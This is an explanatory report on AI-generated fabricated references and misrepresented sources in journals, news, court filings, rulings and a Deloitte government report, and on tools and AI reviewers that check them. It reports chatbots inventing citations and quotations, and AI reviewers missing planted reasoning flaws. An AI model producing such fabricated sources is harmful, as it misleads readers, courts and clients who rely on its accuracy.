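An author who knows that a machine worked on the text can still overlook an invented reference. Topaz told the Chinese business reporter 林 (2026), in *AI催生生物医学科研危机？*, that the *Lancet* audit began with such a mistake. Topaz had used a chatbot to polish a commentary and, knowing that chatbots invent references, had checked them all. After several rounds of revision, the journal's editor questioned one. The chatbot had added a reference to a paper that didn't exist.

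Repeated revision may be part of the problem, because a model can add fake references after the author has checked the existing ones. A psychologist whose published article contained false references told Retraction Watch that new ones appeared each time AI refined the draft. The psychologist deleted some of these references, kept others to verify later in case they were real but hard to find, and then accidentally submitted the wrong version.

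*谁的锅？* (李 and 梅, 2026) describes a commentary on immune tissue around the ageing brain, published in September 2025 in *PNAS*, the journal of the US National Academy of Sciences. The commentary's authors asked Microsoft Copilot, an AI assistant, to turn a list of PubMed identifiers into formatted references, and didn't check the result. Most of the dozen or so references matched nothing in public databases, and *PNAS* retracted the commentary on 6 July 2026. The journal also objected to an AI-generated figure that broke its rules.

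A language model asked to format a reference list can replace a real title with a plausible one unless the software looks up each source by its number. The task seems safer than asking a chatbot for evidence because the author has already chosen the sources.

Sometimes the person named as the author of a fake reference is the one who notices it. The computer scientist Guillaume Cabanac got an automatic alert that a dental journal had cited one of his papers, but he did not recognise the reference. Its title resembled that of a preprint he had posted in 2021, but it named *Nature* as the journal. The dental journal corrected the article in March 2026. An author can discover a fake this way only if the model has used a real person's name. Zhao and colleagues found that authors named in invented references were 22 per cent less likely than usual to match anyone's publication record.

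### Real papers that don't support the claim

Invented references may become less common. Queen and Zou (2026), in *The shelf life of LLM findings*, repeated a 2023 test in which 55 per cent of ChatGPT's citations were fake. The recent models they tried rarely invented any, though some still do. Tay tested 100 references from two specialised academic search tools and found no fakes. These tools search a catalogue first, and ordinary code then checks that each cited paper was among the results. The audits described above stop in early 2026 at the latest. Biomedical papers typically take 100 to 200 days to reach print, so the audits mostly reflect older models.

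A real paper may not support the sentence that cites it. A model can retrieve a genuine study and overstate its findings, or attach a claim from one study to another. Because the cited study exists, looking up its title will only reassure the reader. To catch the mistake, a reviewer has to get the full text, which may be behind a paywall, find the relevant passage and decide whether it supports the claim as worded. This is harder when the study partly supports the claim. If a paper cites a study that found an effect in mice as evidence of the same effect in people, the reference is real and relevant, but the inference is bad.

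People often misrepresent sources without AI's help. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of quotation inaccuracy in medicine* (Baethge and Jergas, 2025) pooled 46 studies that compared claims in medical papers with the works they cited. About 17 per cent of the claims misrepresented the source, and about half of those errors were serious. Serious misrepresentation was therefore roughly 30 times as common as invented references are in PubMed Central, by Zhao's estimate. Most of the evidence on misrepresentation predates chatbots.

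No one knows how much language models have added to that 17 per cent. Zhao and colleagues say it is a more prevalent problem for papers to cite real sources that don't support their claims, but they have no figures of their own. Mohammad Hosseini, who studies research ethics at Northwestern University, told Retraction Watch that researchers are far from being able to detect such errors. Models might even cite more accurately than hurried authors who have only skimmed the papers they cite. The faulty citations in the June round of First Proof came from unedited machine output on very hard problems, so they are weak evidence about ordinary papers.

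### Whether a fake reference means a bad argument

Nobody can have read a paper that doesn't exist, so an invented reference means at the very least that the claim beside it lacks the support it appears to have and that the author didn't check the reference. An author who skipped this check may well have skipped others. Chris Graf, who oversees research integrity at the publisher Springer Nature, told *Nature* that invented references more often than not reflect broader problems with a paper. The high rate of invented references among manuscripts that arXiv rejected fits this, although the references may have prompted some of the rejections.

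The *PNAS* commentary is a counterexample of sorts. If its PubMed numbers were correct, the references with invented titles pointed to real papers, and the argument could have been sound. The dental paper's authors likewise said that the corrupted reference did not affect their conclusions. Ninety-one per cent of the affected papers in the *Lancet* audit had only one or two fabricated references, and Topaz thinks many of these were honest mistakes.

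How much a fabricated reference matters depends on its role in the paper. One that supports an introductory sentence about the importance of a disease may change nothing, but in a review article, the references are the data from which the conclusions are drawn. Topaz and colleagues found 16.7 fabricated references per 10,000 review articles, against 10.6 per 10,000 papers of other types. Reviews have longer reference lists, so some of that difference would appear even if each reference were equally likely to be fake. The worst paper in the audit, on a surgical topic in cancer care, had 18 fabricated references among the 30 the researchers checked.

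No study seems to have compared the reasoning in papers with and without invented references. An example with made-up numbers shows what an editor could learn from them even if the link were fairly strong. Suppose that half of 20,000 papers have a serious flaw in their reasoning, and that 2 per cent of the flawed papers and 0.5 per cent of the sound ones contain an invented reference:

| | Flawed | Sound | Chance that the paper is flawed |
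|---|---|---|---|
| Has an invented reference | 200 | 50 | 80% |
| Has none | 9,800 | 9,950 | 49.6% |

An invented reference would then be a good reason to examine a paper closely. But an editor who relied on references alone would miss 98 per cent of the flawed papers, so a clean list would be almost no evidence that a paper is sound. A long, impressive list is no longer reassuring either. *A controversial proposal for hallucinated references* points out that a bibliography stops being evidence of effort or understanding once it takes almost no work to produce, much as polished prose has.

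### Reviews that a machine wrote

Reviewers can have a language model write their reviews. In *Monitoring AI-Modified Content at Scale*, Liang, Izzo and colleagues (2024) estimated that a model had written or substantially changed between 6.5 and 16.9 per cent of the text in reviews for several AI conferences held after ChatGPT's release. They used a word-frequency method like the one Kusumegi and colleagues used on abstracts. The share was higher in reviews submitted close to the deadline and among reviewers who were less likely to respond to rebuttals. In November 2025 Pangram, which sells the detector it used, reported that about 21 per cent of the reviews for ICLR 2026 were fully AI-generated.

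An editor who isn't told that AI wrote a review is in the same position as any other reader of undisclosed AI text. A detailed report used to be fair evidence that someone had read the paper. The Decoder describes a paper that its authors withdrew from ICLR 2026, saying reviewers had used AI to generate criticisms without reading it. The reviewers criticized the paper for lacking experiments that the authors say it included. This is only the authors' account, but editors can check whether experiments are missing by opening the paper.

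A flaw that a machine-written review fails to mention is harder to notice. Some models may find errors that people miss, and human reviewers found fewer than a third of the planted ones, so a machine-written review isn't necessarily worse than the one it replaces. But editors count reviews as separate opinions, and if two of three reviewers paste the paper into the same model, the editor may have only two. At the detection rate from the *BMJ* trial, the chance that a major error gets past everyone would then rise from 36 to about 51 per cent.

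### Penalties

arXiv has the most widely discussed penalty. Authors face a one-year ban if a submission contains "incontrovertible evidence" that they did not check a model's output, such as hallucinated references or a chatbot's comments left in the text. After the ban, arXiv will take their papers only once a peer-reviewed journal or conference has accepted them. Tay notes that the announcement came in a social-media thread by Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's computer science section, and not on a formal policy page, though Dietterich also confirmed it to *Nature*.

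Policies vary a good deal between journals and conferences. Naddaf and Quill report most of those below, and *The Lancet*'s comes from 林's (2026) interview with its deputy editor Sabine Kleinert, *追问“幽灵文献” 对话《柳叶刀》副主编*.

| Journal, publisher or conference | Response to a hallucinated reference in a submission |
|---|---|
| ICLR 2026 | Rejected every paper in which it confirmed one |
| *The Lancet* | Rejects the paper if the use was inappropriate, even after initially accepting it, and may contact the author's institution if the problem is common there |
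| *Review of International Political Economy* | Rejects the paper and bars the authors from resubmitting it |
| Springer Nature | Withdraws the submission |
| Sage, Taylor & Francis | May reject it, or ask for a revision if the conclusions are unaffected |
| Wiley | May ask the author to clarify minor issues |

Alison Johnston, who co-edits the *Review of International Political Economy*, rejected a quarter of about 100 submissions in January 2026 because of fake references. She looks for them with plagiarism software and then checks the suspicious ones by hand.

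There is less agreement about papers already in print. Howard Bauchner and Frederick Rivara, both former editors of major medical journals, argue in *The Lancet* that any paper with a hallucinated reference should be retracted, because its authors accepted responsibility for the whole paper. Topaz would retract a paper when the fake references are central to its conclusions and correct it when they are incidental. Hosseini and David Resnik, a bioethicist at the US National Institutes of Health, would call invented references research misconduct when they serve as data, as they do in a review. The publisher PLOS doesn't automatically treat them as misconduct, which by definition involves intent.

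Journals have retracted papers on these grounds several times. Springer Nature withdrew a machine-learning book after failing to verify 25 of its 46 references. A journal of population studies retracted an article on fertility in Hong Kong about two months after publishing it, and a senior author stepped down as associate dean. In May 2026 the *Journal of Medical Ethics* retracted a paper by an American high-school student who had used AI to find sources and hadn't checked them. The journal also found signs that someone had manipulated the peer review, so the paper may never have had a genuine reviewer. Retraction Watch's *Above and beyond* (2026) reports that *Disability Studies Quarterly* went further than most by writing to all six scholars whom a retracted article had falsely cited.

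Such cases are still rare. When Topaz and colleagues checked in February 2026, publishers had neither corrected nor retracted 98.4 per cent of the papers in which the audit had found fabricated references.

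## What gets past editors, courts and clients

Peer reviewers at least agree to look for faults. Editors who commission articles, judges who get drafts from clerks and departments that pay for reports mostly expect the writer to have checked the text, and often nobody tells them that a language model helped. How long an error lasts then depends largely on whether anyone else has a reason to look for it.

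### A freelancer nobody could trace

In *Wired and Business Insider remove ‘AI-written’ freelance articles*, Tobitt (2025) reported for the trade publication Press Gazette on Margaux Blanchard, a freelance journalist who may not exist. Wired had published a feature under Blanchard's name about couples who married in online spaces such as the game Minecraft. Several people quoted in it also appear not to exist.

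Wired admitted in Tobitt's *Wired says ‘AI-written’ story did not have ‘proper fact-check process’* that the story never went through a proper fact-check. Trying to phone the couples would probably have raised doubts. The trouble began instead when Wired tried to pay Blanchard, who could not supply enough information for the magazine's payment system and insisted on PayPal or a cheque, according to MediaPost's *'Wired' And 'Business Insider' Take Down AI-Generated Articles*. A suspicious editor ran the story through two AI detectors, and both classified it as probably written by a person.

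The detectors may have been wrong, or a person may have made up the couples. The editor didn't need to know which, because readers had been misled either way.

Wired took the article down in May 2025, but other editors don't seem to have learned what it had discovered. Index on Censorship, a free-expression organisation, didn't remove its own Blanchard article until August, after Press Gazette raised concerns. By then at least four publications had withdrawn her work.

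### A reading list nobody edited

On Sunday 18 May 2025 the Chicago Sun-Times carried a supplement called "Heat Index", with a summer reading list of 15 books. Only five of them existed, according to WORLD's *Newspapers publish AI-generated recommendations of fake books*. The rest were invented titles under real authors' names, such as *Tidewater* by Isabel Allende. The Philadelphia Inquirer had printed the same list the Thursday before.

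The writer, Marco Buscaglia, had used AI for research and not checked the results. He sold the work to King Features, which is owned by the publisher Hearst and licensed the supplement to newspapers. A spokesman for the Sun-Times's parent company told 404 Media, for *Viral AI-Generated Summer Guide Printed by Chicago Sun-Times*, that the company had never reviewed the inserts it bought from King Features, including this one, mainly because they came from a newspaper publisher.

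Looking up 15 titles in an online bookshop would have taken perhaps a quarter of an hour. The Sun-Times left the checking to its supplier, which relied on a writer who had not done it. WBHM's *How an AI-generated summer reading list got published in major newspapers* points out that 20 per cent of the paper's staff had accepted buyouts two months earlier. But the paper had not reviewed these inserts before the buyouts either, so the cuts may have made no difference.

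Readers could make the same check for free, and the list soon went viral. King Features had fired Buscaglia by 22 May, the Associated Press reported in Fortune (2025).

Invented quotations can be even easier to expose when they name a real employer. In June 2026 the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, wrote on Techdirt that the site News-USA Today had quoted five supposed EFF experts in two months, none of whom existed. The EFF only had to know who worked there, whereas a reader would have had to search for each name.

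### Counting invented citations in court

Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the business school HEC Paris, keeps a database of court decisions about AI-invented material. It held 2,334 cases on 23 November 2026, according to Robert (2026), in *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*.

Charlotin's database, *AI Hallucination Cases*, counts court decisions rather than filings, so it omits fake citations that no court mentioned. It includes a decision if the court found or implied that a party had relied on invented content, usually fake citations. It also includes some decisions in which the court discussed an allegation of AI use without confirming it.

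An entry doesn't necessarily mean the court punished anyone. The legal-data company Vaquill AI (2026) analysed the 1,492 American entries on 12 October. People representing themselves accounted for 885 and lawyers for 587. Only 116 of the entries about lawyers recorded a professional sanction.

Self-represented people may well file more invented citations, but they are also easier to catch, because many of them face a lawyer who subscribes to a legal database. A lawyer who cites a fake case against a self-represented opponent runs less risk, since that opponent probably doesn't have a subscription. *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026) shows a similar imbalance in Britain, with 64 per cent of entries categorised as self-represented and 18 per cent as lawyers. Lee, a barrister, warns that the figures do not establish how often either group makes mistakes.

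Charlotin's quarterly count fell from 462 cases in the first quarter of 2026 to 435 in the second and 376 in the third, with 117 so far in the fourth. The recent figures will probably rise, because the database adds some decisions late. It gained 879 entries between 17 May and 23 November, but judging by the quarterly counts, only about 700 decisions date from that period.

Charlotin credits the fall largely to better AI models and tools, but an earlier test did not find steady improvement. In *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) gave eight versions of ChatGPT the same 92 requests for legal documents. About 25 per cent of the citations from GPT-3.5 were fake or attached to the wrong case. That fell to 1.23 per cent with GPT-4o in mid-2024 but rose to 6.57 per cent with GPT-5.1, a model from late 2025. The test ended too early to show whether newer models explain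 this year's fall.

### Why an opposing lawyer is a strong checker

Liu and colleagues give the example of a citation to "In re Grand Jury Subpoenas, 995 F.2d 348". The numbers mean page 348 of volume 995 in a series of published American decisions, but the case on that page is *Malcolm v. National Gypsum Co.* A citation like this is much quicker to disprove than one to an academic paper because there is only one place to look.

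Opposing lawyers have good reasons to check citations. They usually have to read the cases behind an argument to answer it, and an invented case damages the other side's credibility as well as its argument. They may also receive money for finding one, whereas a peer reviewer who finds a fake reference earns nothing. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* describes an Illinois case in which a law firm and one of its partners had to pay $59,500 to the firm that discovered their fake citations.

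In *Flycatcher v. Affable Avenue*, a New York trademark case, the opposing lawyers alerted the court to 13 fake citations and eight real cases with made-up quotations, according to the New York State Bar Association's *Beyond the Mirage*. In *Mata v. Avianca*, the best-known case of this kind, the airline's lawyers challenged decisions that ChatGPT had invented. The lawyers who had cited them responded with supposed copies, which ChatGPT had also written.

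Charlotin's database doesn't record who found each error, so the share that opponents catch is unknown, but they certainly don't catch them all. The ethics specialist Thomas Wilkinson told the ABA Journal for *More courts are coming down on ‘non-offending counsel’ for AI missteps* that lawyers used to check an opponent's citation only if it looked odd or supported an unusual point. A plausible fake citation supporting a familiar rule would easily have passed that test.

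In a California dispute over custody of a dog, a lawyer cited two invented cases in a letter. The opposing lawyer replied without noticing, then put both cases into a proposed order, which the trial judge adopted. The opposing lawyer's client lost and appealed. The appeals court agreed that the judge was wrong to rely on the invented cases, but refused to help him because his own lawyer had submitted the order without checking it.

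Judges have started to give lawyers more reason to check their opponents' filings. In *Noland v. Land of the Free*, another Californian court fined a lawyer $10,000 for fabricated citations and quotations, but refused to award the other side its legal fees, partly because that side had not spotted the fabrications. In March 2026 a federal appeals court also criticised lawyers who had missed their opponents' invented cases, as EDRM's *Court Suggests That Opposing Counsel Also Failed to Check Citations* (2026) explains. Wilkinson calls it a "slippery slope" to punish lawyers whose own filings are accurate.

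Opposing lawyers may not be much of a check on AI-written arguments if they also leave the work to a chatbot. Amir (2026), in *Judge kicks lawyers off cases are finding out both were using AI*, reported in June that a judge had removed lawyers from a case because both sides had used AI to argue it.

### Rulings that no opponent had read

When a lawyer files a brief, the other side can normally respond before the judge decides. But nobody outside the judge's office reads a draft ruling, so any errors in it take effect when the court releases it.

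On 20 July 2025 Henry Wingate, a federal judge in Mississippi, temporarily blocked a state law against diversity programmes in public schools. The order named parties who were not in the case, misquoted the law and referred to four people who appeared nowhere in the case, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Scrutinizes Federal Judges’ Apparent AI Use in Drafting Error-Ridden Rulings*. The state's lawyers, who knew who the parties were and what the law said, asked the court to clarify the order, and Wingate replaced it on 23 July.

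The errors in a ruling by Julien Neals, a federal judge in New Jersey, lasted longer. On 30 June 2025 Neals refused to dismiss a lawsuit by shareholders of CorMedix, a drug company. The ruling misstated the outcomes of three earlier cases and attributed quotations to decisions that did not contain them. A reader had to open the cited decisions to notice these errors.

Lawyers for Outlook Therapeutics had a reason to do that, because shareholders suing the company had cited the CorMedix ruling in support of their case. The lawyers replied that the ruling contained "pervasive and material inaccuracies", and the shareholders stopped relying on it (Today's General Counsel, *Judge Withdraws Opinion After Fabricated Quotes and Legal Errors Are Exposed*, 2025). On 22 July CorMedix's lawyers wrote to Neals about the errors and mentioned that they had already come up in the other case. Their letter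 did not ask for a different result (quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy, *Federal Judge Withdraws Opinion*, 2025). Neals withdrew the ruling the next day.

Neither judge publicly explained AI's part in the errors until a senator asked in October. Wingate (2025) wrote that a law clerk had used Perplexity, an AI search tool, to help draft the order. Neals (2025) wrote that a law-school intern had used ChatGPT for research, against the rules of both the judge's office and the law school. Each judge said the court had released an early draft without the usual review and citation check, so we can't tell from these cases whether that review would have caught the errors.

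Wingate has since required a second clerk to review every draft. Staff must also print each cited case and attach it to the final version, so someone has to find the case but does not have to read it closely.

Neals reached the same result in the corrected ruling of 19 August. Wingate wrote that the errors in the Mississippi order did not affect its core legal reasoning. Both conclusions may have been sound, but readers could not have confirmed that from the sources cited in the original rulings.

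### Deloitte's report to the Australian government

Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations paid Deloitte Australia A$440,000 to review the computer system that the government uses to penalise welfare recipients who miss their obligations. The department had a chance to notice something wrong before the final report, dated 4 July 2025. Emails it released show that on 1 July its staff listed dead links in the footnotes as formatting problems, but a dead link can also be the first sign of an invented source.

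Deloitte's report cited academic papers that did not exist and attributed words to a Federal Court judgment that did not contain them. Christopher Rudge, who researches health and welfare law at the University of Sydney, recognised the problem and alerted the press. A journalist's questions then led the department to demand an urgent explanation from Deloitte, and the Australian Financial Review published the story on 22 August. *Deloitte to Compensate Albanese Government After Employing AI in $440,000 Report* says the report first went online on 4 July, but a department statement in the news outlet Region gives 14 August. The errors were therefore public for between eight days and seven weeks before the newspaper reported them.

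Rudge had no contract with Deloitte to protect and knew the field well enough to doubt the references. The department had paid for the report and presumably wanted to use it. Its staff could have looked up the references too, but they had less reason to doubt them.

Deloitte admitted using AI and agreed to refund part of its fee. The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations posted a corrected version on 3 October and described the changes as a small number of corrections to references and footnotes. RealKM's *Deloitte AI report* (2025), which reproduces the newspaper's account, describes more than a dozen deletions of nonexistent references and footnotes, as well as a rewritten reference list. The department's *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review* (2025) page records another set of corrections on 3 February 2026.

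The October version kept the original recommendations. Rudge noticed that it sometimes replaced one fake reference with five or more new ones. A writer who takes a claim from a source can normally name that source, so such replacements suggest that the claim, though possibly true, came before the references.

According to PQ Magazine's *AI errors ‘star’ in Deloitte report*, Rudge argued that nobody could trust the recommendations when the report rested on a flawed method that Deloitte had not originally disclosed. The department maintained that the substance of the review stood. Outsiders can't settle this from the bad references alone, because much of the work compared the computer system with the government's policies and rules. They could look up the references in minutes, but they would need access to the system to repeat that comparison.

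### Who found the errors

| Text | Check before publication | What exposed the error | How long it took |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wired feature | No proper fact-check | The writer's payment details | Unclear, but Wired removed it in May 2025 |
| Summer reading list | None at the Sun-Times | Readers could look up the titles | Four days at most in Chicago |
| Wingate's order | Draft skipped the usual review | The state's lawyers knew the case | Three days at most |
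| Neals's ruling | Draft skipped the usual review | Lawyers in another case attacked it | 22 days at most |
| Deloitte's report | Department saw dead links | A welfare-law researcher doubted the references | Eight days to seven weeks |

In four of the five cases, the errors surfaced because someone outside the organisation could easily check a name, title or quotation. Most of these people also had something to gain. In the fifth case, the Wired feature, Wired's own staff became suspicious for a reason unrelated to the article's contents.

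The people responsible for the texts could have made the same checks, and often had even better access to the writer. But they trusted the writer or believed someone else had checked.

### Why the known cases are mostly invented sources

Fabricated citations are the most common type of error in Charlotin's database, according to Social Science Space's *A status check on hallucinated case law incidents* (2026). *AI Hallucinations Dominate as the Key Challenge in Legal Cases*, an undated analysis of 342 entries from the database, found invented cases or citations in 91 per cent of them.

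That doesn't mean invented sources are the most common fault in AI-written filings. The mix of known cases depends on how easily people expose each kind of error as well as on how often it occurs:

share of known cases with invented sources = Fp / (Fp + Rq)

Here F is the number of filings with an invented source and p the chance that a court decision exposes one as AI's work. R is the number whose sources are all real but whose reasoning is bad, and q the corresponding chance for those. With made-up numbers, very different situations can produce the same 91 per cent:

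| Filings with an invented source | Of these, exposed | Filings with bad reasoning from real sources | Of these, exposed | Share of known cases with invented sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50 | 100 | 5 | 91% |
| 100 | 50 | 1,000 | 5 | 91% |
| 100 | 50 | 5,000 | 5 | 91% |

The known cases would look the same whether bad reasoning were as rare as invented sources or 50 times as common, so this year's fall in Charlotin's count is not evidence that bad reasoning has become rarer.

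An invented case makes people suspect AI, but a bad inference from a real case looks like the kind of mistake lawyers made long before ChatGPT. In one example from Liu and colleagues, a lawyer cited a real Pennsylvania decision for a defamation rule it does not contain. Judges also reject weak arguments every day without asking who wrote them, so they may catch many of AI's reasoning errors without anyone recording that AI made them.

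Hicks (2026), in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, warns that AI can produce arguments that quietly hurt the client. If a brief leaves out the client's best argument, the other side benefits and has no reason to mention it, so the client may never find out.

Removing an invented source can also hide a bad argument. In *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*, a federal court in Oregon found that lawyers had deleted fake cases from a filing but kept the statements of law those cases were cited to support. The court called this a cover-up. *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a Delaware lawyer who removed the quotation marks from fabricated quotations but kept the false legal claims. A reader would then have to study the cited decision to find the problem, because the brief no longer claimed to quote it and a search for the exact words would prove nothing.

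## Checking a text without relying on who wrote it

Most readers are less well placed to find an error than those lawyers and researchers were, so they need ways of checking that take less effort. For undisclosed AI text, these checks have to examine the claims or the reasoning. AI detectors are no help because they assess only where the prose came from. Looking up a reference replaces very little human judgement, an AI reviewer is supposed to replace much more, and a formal proof replaces almost all the judgement needed to follow an argument.

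### Looking up references

A reference checker splits each reference in a paper or reference list into title, authors, year and journal. It then searches for these in catalogues such as Crossref and OpenAlex, and flags the reference if no record matches closely enough.

Badalova and Mayr (2026), in *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations*, tried five checkers on 104 references that they had verified by hand. Thirty-three were bad, meaning that the work didn't exist or that details such as the authors were wrong. Here d′ measures how well a checker separates bad references from good ones:

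| Checker | Bad references caught, of 33 | Good references flagged, of 71 | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| RefChecker | 32 | 36 | 1.9 |
| CheckIfExist | 31 | 34 | 1.6 |
| Hallucinator | 29 | 28 | 1.4 |
| HalluCiteChecker | 18 | 20 | 0.7 |
| HalRef | 24 | 53 | −0.1 |

RefChecker caught almost all of the bad references but also flagged half of the good ones, and HalRef did no better than chance. The references came from only three documents, one of which contained 26 of the bad ones, so another set of papers could easily change the ranking.

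Kim, Brendel and Reizinger (2026), in *HALLMARK*, built a much larger test, with 2,526 references. About 1,000 were genuine. Most of the rest were genuine references that the researchers had altered, for example by swapping the authors, or references that a model had invented. Twelve language models judged them from memory, and a few other systems could also search catalogues. The last two columns below apply the arithmetic of false accusations from AI detection to some of the results:

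| System | Fakes caught | Real references flagged | Flags that are right if 2% of references are fake | Flags that are right if 0.3% are fake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, from memory | 47.6% | 5.0% | 16% | 3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, from memory | 90.6% | 15.4% | 11% | 2% |
| GPT-5.1 with catalogue searches | 96.7% | 47.8% | 4% | 0.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, from memory | 91.1% | 70.2% | 3% | 0.4% |
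| The researchers' two-stage system | 99.0% | 3.7% | 35% | 7% |

The 0.3 per cent column is closer to what Zhao and colleagues estimated for arXiv and PubMed Central. At that rate, 13 of every 14 flags would be wrong even with the two-stage system. The system's results are also a best case, because Kim and colleagues developed its first stage alongside the test.

GPT-5.1 caught more fake references when it could search, but it tended to flag a reference as soon as one catalogue lacked it, and every catalogue lacks some real papers. The two-stage system avoids much of this problem by applying a fixed set of rules first and passing only the uncertain cases to a language model. Working from memory, GPT-5.1 also did worse on recent papers, wrongly flagging 75.9 per cent of the real references in a set from 2024 and 2025, compared with 41.1 per cent in the main test.

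A large conference can't act on flags like these without people to check them. A checker that wrongly flagged 3.7 per cent of the roughly 700,000 references in submissions to ICLR 2026 would raise about 26,000 false alarms. The conference's actual checker had a "significant false positive rate", according to ICLR (2026). For example, it flagged genuine foreign papers when authors had translated the titles into English. At least three people looked at every paper with a flagged reference before the conference rejected it, and authors could appeal.

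### Checking whether a source supports the claim

A reader can use a catalogue to confirm that a source exists, but not that it supports the sentence citing it. *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (2026) describes a 2025 study by Wu and colleagues in which between 50 and 90 per cent of the answers from seven models were not fully supported by the sources they cited. Even with web search, about 30 per cent of GPT-4o's individual statements lacked support. In a more recent study, van Dort and Heuss looked inside a model that retrieves documents before answering. They found that whether the model attached a citation was separable from whether the statement came from the cited passage. A neat citation is therefore poor evidence that the model used the source.

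Mocan, Angermeir and Kreitz (2026), in *RefVerifier*, present a tool that compares claims with their sources. It takes a whole manuscript and works in four stages:

1. It finds the sentences with citations and works out which part of each sentence a reference is meant to support.
2. It looks up the reference and downloads the full text if it can find a free copy.
3. A language model, GPT-5.6 Terra, picks out the relevant passages in the source.
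4. The model classes the claim as supported, partially supported or not supported, or says that there isn't enough information. It explains its verdict to a human reviewer, who makes the final decision.

The tool took 11 minutes to process a typical paper. The second stage is a serious obstacle because the tool found the full text of only 57.6 per cent of 992 references, with 86 per cent found in computer science and 35 per cent in biomedicine. More than half of the missing sources had no free copy.

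On eight real manuscripts, the tool's verdicts matched a human annotator's 71 per cent of the time. Most of the disagreements were mild false alarms, with the tool choosing "partially supported" for 25 of 118 claims that the annotator considered supported. Measured accuracy depends heavily on how that middle verdict is counted. In another test, on real biomedical citations, Mocan and colleagues gave the model the right passages. It was correct 72 per cent of the time if "partially supported" counted as "supported", but only 32 per cent if it counted as "not enough information".

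Newer models are still worse at identifying some misrepresentations than others. *How Are Citations Wrong?* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, on 1,453 citations, each paired with a passage from the source. The models had to name the error, if there was one. All eight had the most difficulty with errors of meaning, such as stretching a finding about Twitter to cover all social media, and less with changed numbers or names. Reasoning before answering raised their average score for naming the type of error by 13 points out of 100, but raised their score for telling correct citations from incorrect ones by only 1.4 points. Outside the test, a checker would also have to find the right passage first.

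A claim can match its source and still be false. Mocan and colleagues mention a claim about muscle damage that Greenberg traced through a network of 242 papers. It gained authority from repeated citation without data behind it. A tool that compared each paper only with the one it cited could have marked many of those citations as accurate. It would also miss the self-selection in the invented wellness report, because that mistake doesn't involve a citation.

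### AI reviewers

To catch the self-selection, software would have to follow the argument. Dycke and Gurevych (2026), in *Automatic Reviewers Fail to Detect Faulty Reasoning in Research Papers*, tested whether AI reviewers do this. They took 133 papers that leading AI conferences had accepted and treated each one as a chain. The method produces results, the results support conclusions, and the conclusions support the paper's main findings. They then had GPT-4o-mini break one link at a time, which gave 391 damaged copies:

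| Part changed | What the edit did | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Finding | Claimed more than the conclusions support | A system that beat certain earlier ones now beats "all existing models" |
| Conclusion | Added a result that the experiments never produced | A 5 per cent gain in accuracy comes with "an even greater improvement of 7%" |
| Result | Weakened or reversed a result behind a conclusion | A consistency score falls from 0.907 to 0.807 |

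Another 540 copies had only cosmetic changes, such as British spelling, small grammatical mistakes or moved tables. The design is called counterfactual because it shows how a review would have differed if only one thing about the paper had been different. The cosmetic copies are needed for comparison because any change to a paper can alter an AI review. A reviewer that follows the argument should react more to a broken link in the reasoning than to a moved table.

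Dycke and Gurevych tested 12 automatic reviewers. Nine were general models with a reviewing prompt: GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4.1, Phi-4 and two DeepSeek models, most of them with two different prompts. The other three were purpose-built systems called TreeReviewer, Reviewer2 and DeepReviewer. For each altered copy, the researchers measured how far the review differed from the review of the original in three ways: the number of comments about soundness, the share of positive comments and the overall score. They summarised each reviewer's sensitivity as

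z = |average change after logical edits − average change after cosmetic edits| / standard deviation of the changes after cosmetic edits

and averaged it over the three measures. The most sensitive reviewer, Reviewer2, scored 0.126 and the least sensitive 0.018. None reacted significantly more to broken logic than to cosmetic changes on any measure. To make sure that the method could detect a reaction, the researchers also simulated a reviewer that always mentioned the planted flaw and lowered its score, and this one reached 1.702.

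The reviews were unstable as well as insensitive. When a paper had only cosmetic changes, its old and new reviews shared between 27 and 57 per cent of their combined points, depending on the system.

The result is less damning than the paper's title suggests. Some of the edits were slight. A human reviewer might not have changed a score because 0.907 had become 0.807, but no human reviewers took the test. Three researchers examined a sample of the edits and judged that 90.2 per cent harmed the paper's soundness, though they agreed with one another only weakly. The test measures average changes in scores and doesn't record whether a review mentioned the planted flaw. The researchers ran it between May and July 2025, so none of the 12 reviewers used a current model.

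Dycke and Gurevych cite an earlier study by Zhang and Abernethy that looked more promising. In it, GPT-4o-mini found around 40 per cent of the errors in a set of retracted papers. Dycke and Gurevych suspect that many of those errors called for background knowledge more than reasoning. A model can recognise a wrong textbook formula because it has seen the right one many times, but it can't learn from its training whether a table in a particular paper supports that paper's conclusion.

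AI critics may therefore do more good as assistants than as replacements. Dycke and Gurevych cite another experiment, published by Dycke and others in 2025, in which human reviewers benefited from AI help with the steps that required specialist knowledge. Whether such help saves time depends largely on how often the critic raises false alarms. Suppose a report contains 40 inferences, two of them bad, and a critic catches 60 per cent of bad inferences but also objects to 20 per cent of sound ones. On average it will raise about nine objections, of which about one will be right. Checking nine objections is less work than checking 40 inferences, but the reader has to recognise which objection is right, and there is a 16 per cent chance that the critic will miss both errors. The tests of reference checkers show that false alarms can be very common, but they don't establish how often a current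 model would object to a sound argument.

### How a computer checks a proof

In mathematics, software can check every step of an argument with certainty. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) defines a formal proof as one checked exhaustively, down to the fundamental rules of logic. Such a proof usually has far too many steps for a person to check, so a computer does it. Lean is the most popular program for this among mathematicians.

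Lean treats a statement as a type, which is a category of object, and a proof of the statement as an object of that type. For example, a proof that even numbers have even squares is a function that takes a proof that a number is even and returns a proof that its square is even. Given a proof that 4 is even, it returns a proof that 16 is even. Given a proof that 5 is odd, it produces an error, because that is the wrong type of object. A long proof combines many such steps. A small program called the kernel checks them all and rejects any that doesn't fit, however well someone has explained it.

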